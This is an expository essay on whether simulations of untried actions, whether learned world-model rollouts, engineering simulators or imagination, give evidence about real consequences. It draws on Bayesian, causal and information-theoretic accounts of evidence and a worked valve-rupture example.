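# Whether simulating an untried action gives evidence about its real consequences

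## World models, rollouts and untried actions

A world model is a representation, in a mind or a machine, that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation. A person uses one to judge whether a sofa will go up the stairs before lifting it. Engineers build world models as computer programs, and machine-learning researchers train neural networks on recorded experience to make the same kind of prediction. People can use any of these to predict the outcome of an action that nobody has taken. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the predicted outcome is evidence about what the action would really do.

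The idea has a long history. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace it to Kenneth Craik in 1943 and follow it through the cognitive science of the 1960s, control theory and early robot planning. In the standard form, on their account, a world model gives probabilities for the possible courses of future states, given the present state and the actions to come:

$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\ a_{t:t+H-1})$$

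Here $x_t$ stands for the state at time $t$, the $a$ terms for the actions over the next $H$ steps, and the $x$ terms on the left for the states that follow. The full formula also has a term for instructions in words. A state may be a camera image, a list of physical quantities or a compressed code. Under this definition, the predicted future has to change with the action, so a program that generates realistic video of a kitchen regardless of what the robot in it does would not qualify. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, classes a system that maps a camera image straight onto the next movement as mainly a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

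A rollout is one run of a world model through a sequence of actions, which produces a simulated course of events. The same survey describes a learned simulator as a world model with a repeatable rollout interface. A user can return to the same starting point repeatedly and try a different action each time, which is seldom possible in a real kitchen or factory.

### Three kinds of simulator

Imagination is the most familiar kind of simulation. Egeland (2024), in *Imagination Cannot Generate Empirical Justification or Knowledge*, describes a standard case in which a shopper finds a bed she likes, remembers that her bedroom doorway is unusually narrow, and pictures herself carrying the bed through it. Pedrini (2024), in *Imaginative Justification and the Phenomenology of Imagination*, uses a nearly identical case with a table and follows the philosopher Fabian Dorsch's account of the steps.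 The shopper sees the table and recalls the door. She pictures both in one space, each at the size she saw or remembers. Then she imagines turning and moving the table, holding the sizes constant, and checks whether it clears the frame. Pedrini worries that the pictured table may shrink a little on the way through without the shopper noticing.

What people imagine also depends on their understanding of how objects move, which can be systematically wrong. In *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, Kinberg and Levy cite experiments in which many people, some with a background in physics, expected an object shot out of a curved tube to keep curving, when it actually travels straight.

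The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. A program that simulates a severe storm, for example, uses equations from physical theory that treat the air as a continuous fluid. It divides space into cells and time into short intervals, and computes the state of the cells at each interval from their state at the previous one. The result approximates a solution of the equations because the program replaces smooth change with small jumps. To simulate an action such as seeding clouds, a meteorologist changes the corresponding quantities and runs the program again.

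*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn from recorded robot experience. Given the starting view and a sequence of arm movements, such a network generates the camera images that should follow. No one programs in the law of gravity or an object's friction, so the network has to learn their effects from the recordings. In some of the tests, a robot arm had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. In one pair of trials from the same starting position, the original movements succeeded on the real arm and an altered version failed, but the network's prediction for the altered version looked like a success.

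Models often combine theory with recorded data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mostly use computer simulations where they have established principles, and often turn to machine learning where they do not know the causal relationships. But some climate scientists place neural networks inside equation-based models to model cloud processes that the equations represent poorly, and modellers in many fields put much work into calibrating their equations against observations.

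### How a learned world model makes a rollout

*K-PWM* (2026) describes an influential 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that combines a compressed representation of what the camera sees, a recurrent predictor (a network that carries a memory from one step to the next) and a controller that selects actions. In a rollout, the controller or a person supplies the actions, and the representation and predictor are used to simulate the results.

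Suppose the task is to push a cup across a table. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, which is much smaller than the image. The user specifies an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward. From the latent state and the action, the predictor computes the latent state one step later. That predicted state then becomes the input to the next step, together with the next action, and the cycle repeats until the actions run out. A decoder can turn any of the latent states back into an image for a person to inspect. With $f$ for the predictor and a hat for anything predicted:

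$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = f(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Only $z_t$ comes from a camera. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) see this step as the special merit of these systems because it lets an engineer compare the predicted responses to two actions without carrying out either.

From the second step on, the predictor works from its own output, which researchers sometimes call dreaming. An early mistake can therefore affect every later prediction. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) measured this effect in newly generated grid worlds, where agents moved for 512 steps and the world model had to predict rooms they had already visited. Models of one design family could use earlier frames when those frames were real, but lost almost all of that ability when the frames were their own predictions.

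Many world models also include chance. At each step of a rollout, the model assigns a probability to each possible next state and draws one of them. Two rollouts of the same action can therefore end differently, and a user who runs thousands can count how often each ending occurs.

### The valve, and four degrees of being untried

A hypothetical plant has a log of 400 valve openings, all slow. Engineers fit a simulator to the log, adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the pressures that followed each opening. Opening the valve fast would speed up production, but no one has ever done it. The operator simulates 10,000 fast openings, each from slightly different starting conditions, and the pipe ruptures in 2 of them, a simulated frequency of 1 in 5,000.

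The simulator might use flow equations with a few coefficients tuned to the log, or a network that learned everything from the log, and the count of ruptures doesn't show which. The operator has good reason to try fast openings in simulation first. If the real rupture rate were also 1 in 5,000, 400 real fast openings would have about a 92% chance of producing no ruptures, and any rupture that did occur could injure people nearby.

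An untried action is one that nobody has taken in the relevant kind of situation, so there is no record of its outcome. This definition depends on which situations count as relevant, because no two are exactly alike and every action is new in some respect. The mildest case is a familiar action in a slightly new situation, such as a slow opening on a morning a little colder than any in the log.

A new combination of familiar actions is further from past experience. Operators may have opened the valve slowly and run the backup pump hundreds of times each, but never done both at once. Two flows that are harmless separately can together produce a pressure that neither reaches alone.

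To predict the result of a familiar action at a new magnitude, a simulator must extrapolate beyond the range of its recorded data. Xu and colleagues created graded series of such actions from successful robot demonstrations. They kept the early movements unchanged and, from a chosen moment, altered one feature by increasing amounts, such as how far the gripper overshot on its approach. They ran each altered version and recorded what happened rather than assuming it would fail.

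The untried actions furthest from past data are those that introduce a cause the data doesn't contain. For example, someone pumps a new solvent through the pipe and it eats into the seals, which no liquid in the log ever did.

This ordering is only a rough guide to how inaccurate a prediction will be. Gaggar and colleagues trained a predictor only on expert demonstrations. It predicted the states along an expert's path with low error but was less reliable at predicting how a different action would change them.

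The fast opening may be just a familiar action at a new magnitude, with the same valve turning the same way but faster, or its speed may introduce a new cause. If a fast opening sends a strong pressure wave down the pipe and slow openings never do, then the log has no record of what is most likely to burst the pipe. The operator cannot tell from 400 slow openings alone which description is right. How far she can rely on the log depends on which one is right and on the log's coverage, the range of situations and actions it contains.

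### Evidence, justification and the disagreement

Evidence for a claim is something whose occurrence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and which should therefore change a person's confidence in the claim. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* gives the Bayesian version: a person regards E as evidence for a hypothesis H if and only if she thinks H more probable given E than without it, or $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. The two formulations agree. By Bayes's theorem,

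$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

and $P(E)$ is a weighted average of the probability of E if H is true and its probability if H is false. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 exactly when E is more probable under H than under its denial.

Let H be the claim that real fast openings rupture the pipe less than once in 1,000. Suppose the operator starts at even odds on H, and that a simulator of this sort would produce a rupture count this low 80 times in 100 if H were true and 40 times in 100 if it were false. Then the count of 2 in 10,000 should raise her probability for H from 1/2 to 2/3. If the simulator would produce such a low count 80 times in 100 either way, she should stay at 1/2, and another ten million runs would not help her. Which case she is in depends on whether the engineers would have had a different log, or chosen different equations, if fast openings were dangerous,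 and so whether the simulator would have produced a different count. One candidate for this link between plant and count is causal contact, a chain of causes that connects the evidence to what it is evidence about.

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent grounds for believing Newton's physics, although Einstein later showed it to be wrong. A belief can also be true without being justified. If the operator trusts the fast opening because the simulator has good graphics, and the pipe holds, she was right by luck. Myers, in *The Epistemic Status of the Imagination*, holds that imagining can justify beliefs about the actual world, but that this justification is fallible, that further information can defeat it, and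 that it is usually weaker than what the person would get by looking.

Evidence and justification are closely related but different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence lists justifying belief as one of several roles the concept has to fill, and says it is doubtful that any one thing could fill them all. In the philosophy of science, evidence is what confirms or refutes theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence*. The difference matters to the operator because she can have some evidence that the fast opening is safe, but not enough to justify believing it. Raising the probability that it is safe from 1/2 to 2/3 would hardly make that belief reasonable.

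Her colleagues disagree about what the 2 ruptures mean. Some think she has learned something about fast openings, because the engineers built the simulator from what they know about the pipe and how it behaved on 400 occasions. The runs work out what this implies for a faster opening, which nobody could do in their head. Others think she has learned only about the simulator, because each run returned what its rules and fitted numbers produce for the inputs she chose, and neither the rules nor the numbers drew on any fast opening.

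Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about computer simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gilbert and Troitzsch, who wrote in 1999 that someone running a simulation is experimenting with a model rather than the phenomenon itself. It replies that experimenters do not always work on the exact system they want to learn about either, so in both cases someone has to argue that the result applies to that system. Norton and Suppe went further, arguing that a valid simulation is literally an experiment if certain formal relations hold between the model, the physical system and the computer. The encyclopedia objects that few real simulations meet those conditions.

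Writers on imagination disagree in a similar way. Egeland argues that a shopper who pictures a bed in a doorway only draws out information she already had. Amy Kind, whom he opposes, argues that a computer programmer can learn from the output of a program that contains only what she put in.

Everyone at the plant agrees that one real fast opening would be evidence about what fast openings do. They disagree about whether anything in the log, the simulator's rules or the fitting makes the count of 2 depend on what real fast openings would do.

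## What causal contact evidence needs

One way to decide whether the count of 2 ruptures is evidence is to ask what caused it. In *What is Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to what a person wants to know about. His example is an untied shoelace. Sunlight reflects off the lace into the eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and the brain forms a picture of an untied lace. A tied lace would have reflected the light differently and led to a different belief.

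A causal link is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers, but also beeps when someone enters losing ones. The numbers cause the beep, and nobody can learn from it whether a ticket has won. He therefore requires that the event happen differently depending on the state of the thing in question. In technical terms, there must be mutual information between the two:

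$$I(E;H)=\sum_{e,h} P(e,h)\,\log\frac{P(e,h)}{P(e)\,P(h)}$$

Here $e$ ranges over what a person might observe and $h$ over the possible states of the thing she wants to know about. The sum is zero if the two are independent, as the beep and the winning ticket are, and positive otherwise.

The purely probabilistic definition of evidence doesn't mention causes. It can be written with odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

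The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and E is evidence for H if this ratio is greater than 1. In the operator's earlier calculation, it was 2. For a claim that is either true or false, mutual information is positive exactly when some possible observation has a likelihood ratio other than 1, so the two definitions agree about when there is something to learn. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the probabilistic definition specifies what evidence is, while the causal one explains how a camera or a brain gets evidence.

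Another commenter gave an example in which observing a cause doesn't change the probability of its effect. Someone deals two cards face down from a shuffled pack and promises to put a monument on the Moon if and only if their colours match. The right-hand card helps determine whether the monument goes up. But someone who turns that card over and sees red should still put the probability of a monument at 25/51, as she did before. The colour would help her only if she also knew something about the left-hand card. Similarly, a simulator can have a causal link to a plant and still produce a count that shouldn't change the operator's opinion.

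Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who starts by writing at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then writes down an 85% probability that box B contains the diamond. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's estimate but not the arguer's conclusion, which depended only on who paid him.

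### The argument against simulation

A colleague who dismisses the 2 ruptures could argue like this:

1. Evidence about an outcome must be in causal contact with that outcome.
2. The outcome of an untried action has not happened, and may never happen.
3. Nothing can be in causal contact with an outcome that has not happened.
4. Therefore, nothing in a simulator is evidence about the outcome of an untried action.

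The conclusion follows from the premises, but "causal contact" is ambiguous. Suppose it means that the outcome has affected the evidence. The third premise is then true, because a future rupture can't affect a simulator today. But the first premise would then be much too strict. Astronomers can predict next year's eclipse to the minute from measurements of the Moon's orbit, although the eclipse has had no effect on those measurements. Under the first premise, those measurements wouldn't be evidence about the eclipse.

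The strict reading would also rule out all evidence about the future, including the tests that the colleague wants to run in place of the simulation. Everyone at the plant agrees that a real fast opening would be evidence about what fast openings do. But today's fast opening is not an effect of tomorrow's, so on this reading it would be no evidence about tomorrow's.

If causal contact can also run through a common cause, the first premise is far more plausible, because the Moon's present motion causes both the astronomers' measurements and the eclipse. But the third premise is then false, because the eclipse is in causal contact with the measurements before it happens. The argument needs a single meaning of "causal contact" that makes both premises true, and neither of these meanings does.

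### Knowledge through a common cause

Alvin Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) works out this kind of link in detail, in response to a puzzle about beliefs that are true and well supported but correct only by luck. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith picks at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Goldman argued that Smith's belief, though true and based on good evidence, isn't knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing it. He proposed that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with the person's belief in it.

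In the simplest cases, the fact causes the belief. A volcano erupts and leaves lava, and centuries later a traveller sees the lava and infers the eruption. If someone had removed that lava and someone else had later scattered other lava there for show, the traveller would still correctly believe that the volcano had erupted, but wouldn't know it.

Goldman saw that knowledge of the future needs a different pattern, because a future event can't cause a present belief. In his example, a man intends on Sunday to go downtown on Monday, and tells a friend. The friend concludes that he will go, and he does. The man's intention caused both the friend's belief and the trip, which Goldman calls Pattern 2. In a variant, the man drops his plan, but on Monday a kidnapper forces him downtown at gunpoint. The friend's belief is still true, but the intention no longer causes the trip, so Goldman says the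 friend didn't know.

Similarly, suppose the plant's simulator predicts that the pipe will hold because its walls are strong. In fact the walls are too weak, and the pipe survives its first fast opening only because an unnoticed leak upstream keeps the pressure down. The prediction comes true, but not because of anything the simulator represented.

According to *An Application in Epistemology* (2021), a seminar handout, Goldman disowned his causal theory of knowledge in 1976, and such theories now have virtually no defenders. But the reply to the argument against simulation needs only a weaker claim, that a common cause can make one thing evidence about another, whatever else knowledge requires.

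One objection is that common causes might seem to make everything evidence about everything else, since the Big Bang is presumably a common cause of almost everything. The handout replies on Goldman's behalf that he required the knower to reconstruct the important links in the causal chain, and hardly anyone has done that from the Big Bang to a belief. For evidence, Yudkowsky's lottery machine suggests a more direct answer. The colour of the simulator's buttons and the strength of the pipe both go back to the Big Bang, but a weaker pipe would not have come with different buttons.

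### From the pipe to the rollout

The physicist and philosopher Hans Reichenbach connected common causes with probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states his principle for two events A and B that are positively correlated, so that $P(A\cap B)>P(A)P(B)$, when neither causes the other. According to the principle, they have a common cause C that makes them independent once it is taken into account:

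$$P(A\cap B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C)$$

An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle describes two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together. Anyone who noticed this would suspect a shared source underground.

Researchers who draw causal diagrams use a more general rule, the causal Markov condition. Each variable in a diagram must be independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known. If two things are correlated, one must cause the other or they share a cause, or else the diagram is missing an arrow. Yudkowsky applies this to beliefs. If a man can name cards before anyone turns them over, the cards affect his guesses, his guesses affect the cards, or some third thing affects both. On this view, expecting a belief to match the world without any of these links is a mistake.

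Neither rule holds without exception. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, Reichenbach's principle does not appear to be universally valid, and people disagree about when it is. Two quantities that rise steadily for unrelated reasons, such as a child's height and the price of bread, will be correlated over several years even though no common cause explains the correlation. Mathematical facts are another difficulty, because a calculator's display is good evidence about the product of two large numbers even though the product doesn't cause anything. So it is safer to treat the requirement of causal contact as a good rule for physical events than as part of what "evidence" means.

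For the valve, the common cause is the mechanism: the pipe, the valve and the liquid, with whatever properties determine how the pressure behaves. The mechanism produced the log, the engineers fitted the simulator to the log, and the simulator produced the count. The same mechanism would produce the result of a real fast opening:

$$\text{mechanism}\to\text{log}\to\text{fitted simulator}\to\text{rollouts}$$

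$$\text{mechanism}\to\text{real outcome}$$

No arrow runs from the real outcome to the rollouts, and none is needed. With M for the mechanism, R for the simulated result and O for the real outcome, the diagram implies

$$P(R,O)=\sum_M P(M)\,P(R\mid M)\,P(O\mid M)$$

The simulated result can be evidence about the real outcome only if different mechanisms would make a difference to both.

For example, suppose the operator knows that the pipe is either tough or brittle, with equal probability. Fast openings burst a tough pipe once in 5,000 times and a brittle one once in 50, so before she runs the simulator, her probability of a rupture on one fast opening is 1.01%. A brittle pipe also responds a little differently to slow openings, so it would have produced a different log, and the engineers would have fitted different coefficients. Suppose the resulting simulator gives a low rupture count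 90% of the time if the pipe is tough and 20% of the time if it is brittle. After a low count, the operator should raise her probability that the pipe is tough to 9/11, or about 82%. Her probability of a rupture on one fast opening then falls to 0.38%, even though the fast opening has not yet happened.

If slow openings instead strained the pipe so little that tough and brittle pipes produced the same log, the simulator would give a low count equally often for either, and the operator's estimate should stay at 1.01%. Every arrow in the diagram would remain, because the mechanism would still cause the log and the log would still determine the coefficients. But the log would not reflect the property that matters for fast openings. Causal contact with the pipe is not enough unless it extends to that property, and the most serious doubt about the operator's count is whether it does.

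The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein requires an explanatory connection between evidence and hypothesis instead of a causal one. A man who takes contraceptive pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills aren't evidence that he won't, because they have nothing to do with why he won't. The connection is explanatory if the hypothesis explains the evidence, the evidence explains the hypothesis, or something else explains both (Newman, 2012, *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*). A tough pipe could explain both a low simulated count and an uneventful real opening, so a rollout can meet this requirement too.

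Achinstein's preferred concept also requires the hypothesis to be true. In his example, a doctor sees spots on a patient's belly and takes them as evidence of measles, but later tests show that a rare virus caused them. On Achinstein's account, the spots were only potential evidence of measles. Likewise, the operator couldn't tell whether she had evidence in the stricter sense until she knew whether fast openings were safe. Newman reports that critics such as Philip Kitcher similarly complain that scientists cannot use the concept to guide their judgments. Potential evidence is the more useful concept for someone who has to decide before the valve opens.

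### When nobody ever takes the action

So far there has been a real outcome to predict, even if it lies in the future. But if the operator decides against fast openings and the company demolishes the plant, that outcome never occurs. The second branch of the diagram then ends at the mechanism, and there is no outcome for a common cause to connect to the rollouts.

The rollouts can still be evidence about the mechanism, for example about whether the pipe is tough. They can also bear on the conditional claim that if someone had opened the valve fast, the pipe would probably have held. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* favours an approach to such claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which treats a counterfactual as an altered version of a causal system. For the valve, this means keeping the pipe, the liquid and the laws of physics as they are, replacing the slow turn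 with a fast one, and asking what would follow.

A revised version of Goldman's theory allows for evidence of this kind. Goldman had difficulty with general truths, such as that all humans are mortal, because a generalisation doesn't seem to cause anyone's belief in it. He answered that if a fact causes something, any fact logically related to it causes that thing too. *An Application in Epistemology* gives a counterexample. Suppose I dropped a piece of chalk and this caused it to break. "I dropped the chalk, and there are infinitely many primes" is logically related to "I dropped the chalk", so Goldman's answer implies that the combined fact also caused the break, though the primes had nothing to do with it. The handout replaces logical relations with grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. For instance, Socrates' death grounds the fact that Xanthippe is a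 widow.

Once grounding is included, the mechanism can connect the rollouts to the conditional claim. The pipe's strength helped cause the log, and it also grounds the fact that the pipe would have survived a fast opening. Neither relation requires a fast opening to occur.

Engineers rely on the same connection when they test samples. To find out how strong a bridge is, they may crush a block of concrete from the batch used to build it. They hope the bridge never carries a load close to its breaking point, but the crushed block is still evidence about what such a load would do, because the same mixing and curing produced the concrete in both. Anyone who rejects rollouts merely because the action never occurs would have to reject the block test for the same reason.

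It would also be strange if the value of the operator's evidence depended on what she later decided. Suppose she runs the simulation on Tuesday and decides on Friday whether to open the valve fast. Tuesday's rollouts are evidence about the mechanism and the conditional whatever she decides, and they are also about an actual outcome if she opens it fast. Her decision doesn't change Tuesday's count or the support it gives.

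This concedes to the colleague who raised the argument that if nobody takes the action, the rollouts are not, strictly, evidence about its outcome. Nobody will then observe an outcome that could correct a mistaken prediction. The conditional claim can also be hard to establish from records of what did happen. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a resistor in a circuit, where one might say that the voltage causes the current or that the current causes the voltage. With suitable settings, the two arrangements behave identically but would respond differently to interference, so someone who only watched the circuit could not tell them apart. The operator has the same difficulty if two kinds of pipe produce the same log of slow openings and differ only in how they would respond to a fast one.

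If the mechanism involves chance, there may be no definite answer to whether the pipe would have burst on a particular occasion. The operator can then claim only that a fast opening would have had a certain probability of bursting it. That probability is usually what she needs to decide, but it is less informative than a record of what happened.

### Four test cases

The discussion so far suggests that a rollout is evidence about an untried action if two conditions hold. First, the simulator's contents depend causally, even if indirectly, on the mechanism that would produce the real outcome. Second, a relevant difference in that mechanism would have changed the rollout in some way. Four unusual simulators illustrate these conditions.

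In the first case, an artist animates a fast opening by hand, and the pipe holds. If the plant's owner ordered that ending, the film depends on the order, as the arguer's sentence depended on his fee. It would have looked the same for a pipe that was about to burst, and more realistic drawing wouldn't help. Imagination raises a similar worry, since people can often choose what they picture. But suppose the artist has maintained such pipes for thirty years and draws what she expects to see. Her experience with similar pipes shaped her expectations, and she drew the film from them, so it is weak evidence about this pipe even though no computer calculated anything. Goldman treats testimony in the same way, as a chain from a fact to one person's belief, then to what that person says, and then to a listener's belief.

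A sophisticated simulator can still fail to provide evidence about real ruptures. If an engineer keeps adjusting the coefficients until the simulated ruptures stop, and would have continued for as long as it took, the final count depends on the engineer's aim. Even if the equations are excellent and the log is accurate, the operator should give the result of zero ruptures no more weight than the commissioned film.

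In the second case, someone has fitted the simulator to a log from the wrong plant. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes a similar case. A thermometer in his room reads 72°F, and another person's room happens to be at the same temperature. The thermometer carries information about his room because it wouldn't read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature. It carries no information about the other room, whose temperature could change without affecting the reading. Likewise, a simulator fitted to plant B carries no information about plant A if the two are alike only by coincidence.

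However, plants are often alike for a reason, such as having pipes from the same batch. Suppose the operator of plant A thinks there is a 70% chance that her pipe and plant B's came from the same batch, in which case they are equally tough or brittle. If they didn't, she considers them unrelated. Using the earlier figures, a low count from plant B's simulator should raise her probability that her own pipe is tough from 50% to about 72%, compared with 82% for a simulator fitted to her own log. The common cause is now the factory that made both pipes, and the evidence is weaker because she isn't sure they came from the same batch.

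If nobody tells her about the mix-up, she will give the count too much weight, though she may be reasonable in doing so. Goldman would say that even if her conclusion is correct, she doesn't know it. He describes a reader who misses a misprinted "not" in a newspaper and so comes to believe what the reporter really wrote. A causal chain connects the event to the reader's belief, but the reader is wrong about how it connects them.

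The third simulator is right by chance. An engineer chose its coefficients by rolling dice, and it gives a rupture rate of 1 in 5,000, which is the true rate. The dice would have fallen the same way if the pipe were brittle, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An operator who knows how the engineer chose the coefficients should ignore the result, even though it is correct. Dretske makes a similar contrast between tea leaves and a barometer. A prediction from tea leaves may be correct, but the leaves carry no information about a person's future unless their arrangement depends on what the person is going to do. A barometer does depend on the state of the atmosphere, which also affects the coming weather.

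Suppose a thousand engineers each build a simulator by rolling dice, and each has a 1% chance of getting close to the true rate. About ten will succeed. If someone publishes only those ten simulators, their success gives no reason to trust them about the next action. But if one simulator, chosen in advance, kept predicting new results correctly, the operator would have reason to suspect that it had some connection with the plant that she hadn't known about.

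In the fourth case, a technician makes an exact copy of a well-fitted simulator and runs it on a computer that has never had any connection with the plant. The copy is as good as the original. Dretske calls the general rule the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The copy has the history it needs, which leads back to the plant through the original.

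Dretske holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, gives it a probability of 1. One of his reasons is that a lower threshold would break the xerox principle. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, B given C and A given B could each have a probability of 0.91 while A given C fell below 0.9. The operator's count falls far short of Dretske's standard, so it is evidence only in the weaker sense of changing a probability. The support it gives her can weaken at every noisy step from the pipe to the log and from the log to the coefficients, and only exact copying preserves all of it.

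By an extraordinary coincidence, the dice could produce a simulator identical to the fitted one. Both programs would give the same count, but only the fitted program's count would be evidence about the pipe, because only its numbers were fitted to the log. An operator who found only the dice-made program would have no reason to trust it. If she compared the two programs and saw that they matched, she could rely on either, because the comparison would connect the dice-made program to the log.

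However, a copy adds no independent evidence, because any mistake in the original is in the copy too. The operator should therefore keep her probability of a tough pipe at 82%. If she treated the two programs as independent, she would multiply the likelihood ratio of 4.5 by itself and raise that probability to about 95%. Both programs also represent the plant as it was when the engineers recorded the log, so neither accounts for any corrosion in the pipe since then.

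## Whether imagining an action can justify a belief about its outcome

Most simulations of untried actions happen in people's heads and can't be inspected the way a computer simulation's equations and log can. A shopper runs one when she pictures a bed going through her bedroom doorway and buys the bed because it fitted in the picture. Her picture is evidence that the bed will fit only if a narrower doorway would have changed it. Philosophers long doubted that imagination could meet this standard.

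Myers, in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, calls the view that imagining can never justify a belief about the actual world "pessimism", and its denial "optimism". An optimist in this sense can accept that people often imagine badly and that they could have reached the same belief in another way. An optimist can also hold either that imagining creates new justification or that it only passes on justification a person already had.

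The dispute is mainly about imagining with mental images. Few pessimists object if the shopper merely supposes that the bed is 140 cm wide and works out what follows, because that is ordinary hypothetical reasoning. Many also accept that imagining can show what is possible. But the shopper wants to know whether the bed will actually go through, and she can picture many things that are possible but false.

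### Imagining at will

Wittgenstein held that imaginings teach us nothing about the external world because they are subject to the will. Colin McGinn made a similar point in 2004, in a passage that Egeland quotes: strong evidence against something doesn't stop anyone from imagining it, because a person who merely imagines is not trying to find out how things are. Egeland's earlier paper, *Imagination Cannot Justify Empirical Belief* (2019), repeats Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison for this worry, which is that nobody gets richer by handing herself a dollar. The shopper can picture a doorway two metres wide at will, but she has no such control over how wide the real one looks when she stands in front of it.

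However, she may control how an imagining starts without controlling how it ends. Dorsch (2016), in *Knowledge By Imagination*, gives the example of someone who writes new words to a tune for a friend's wedding. To check the length, he sings the words in his head and finds that they run out before the melody does. He chose the words and the tune, but not which would finish first. Similarly, the shopper decides to picture the bed on its side and to keep its size fixed. As long as she sticks to that decision, she doesn't choose whether a corner hits the door frame. Timothy Williamson thinks that sticking to such a decision takes little effort, because the imagination develops a scenario realistically by default.

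Myers prefers to reply that reasoning is voluntary too, since people choose what to reason about and how. An accountant decides which columns to add and could write down any total she liked, but people still accept that addition can justify her belief about the total. If voluntary control kept imagination from justifying beliefs, it would keep most reasoning from justifying them too.

This seems a good answer to the general argument, but wanting a particular outcome can still distort what someone imagines. A shopper who badly wants the bed may picture it jamming, then imagine it a little slimmer, and stop when it goes through. She is like the engineer who adjusts the plant's simulator until the simulated ruptures stop, except that the engineer leaves a list of coefficients that a colleague can check, while she may not even notice that she changed anything.

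### Out of touch with the world

Pessimists also argue that an image isn't connected to its object, which makes imagining insensitive to the world in a way that perception isn't. If the bed in the shop were ten centimetres wider, the shopper would see a wider bed. But if a builder narrowed her doorway while she was out, she would still picture the old one. Sartre concluded that "the image teaches nothing". Myers notes that the two arguments can be combined into the claim that imagining is insensitive to the world because people can imagine what they please.

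The builder example shows that the shopper's image doesn't track the doorway from minute to minute, but the image can still depend on how the doorway was when she last saw it. If the doorway had been narrower then, she would now remember and picture a narrower one. Like the plant's simulator, her image can be out of date.

Here too Myers compares imagining with reasoning, which is only as sensitive to the world as its inputs. A traveller who plans a journey from last year's timetable, with no reason to think it has changed, may reason well and reach a conclusion that is justified but false. The shopper is in the same position after the builder's visit. If this kind of insensitivity ruled out justification, nobody could justifiably infer anything from a false belief.

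Imagination may be linked to reality by more than memories of particular objects. Langland-Hassan and Daniel Williams argue that processes outside a person's control determine how an imagined scene develops, and that regularities in her environment have shaped those processes. On their view, the shopper can picture the bed keeping its shape without being taught the geometry of rigid bodies, partly because she has spent her life among furniture that keeps its shape.

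Sartre also made the slightly different claim that we learn nothing new from an image. Even if he was right, what the shopper already knew could justify her belief, so Myers doesn't count the claim as an argument for pessimism.

### What has to constrain the picture

These replies work only if something keeps the shopper's picture realistic. In *Imagination Through Knowledge*, Spaulding concludes that imagination supplies ideas, which other capacities have to evaluate. In her example, a man sees John making fun of Mary and wonders why. He can easily imagine that John dislikes her, that John likes her and wants her attention, or that John is just bored, so he needs some other ability to judge which is plausible. Similarly, the shopper can picture the bed going through or getting stuck.

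Kind (2016), in *Imagining Under Constraints*, gives imagination a larger role. She argues that people can learn from imagining when they restrict it in the light of facts about the world. Egeland paraphrases her two constraints:

- The reality constraint: a person must imagine the world as it really is in all relevant respects.
- The change constraint: if she imagines a change to the world as she believes it to be, all and only the relevant consequences of that change must guide her.

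In the bed example, the reality constraint covers the starting point. The shopper has to imagine the bed and the doorway at their true sizes, and include the wall a metre in front of the door if there is one. It doesn't matter if she gets the colour of the paint wrong. The change constraint covers what happens when she moves the bed. As she tips it, the top corner rises and may hit the frame. She breaks this constraint if she leaves out that consequence or adds one that doesn't follow, such as the frame bending a little.

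Myers objects that people have no direct access to the facts that are supposed to constrain their imagining. The shopper can fit her mental picture only to what she believes or remembers about the doorway. Egeland agrees, and adds that imagination guided by reality without any mental intermediary would be closer to clairvoyance. Kind, however, presents her constraints as ideals rather than strict requirements. Myers later suggested that the constraints describe what successful imagining is, and that people use their beliefs and memories to achieve it.

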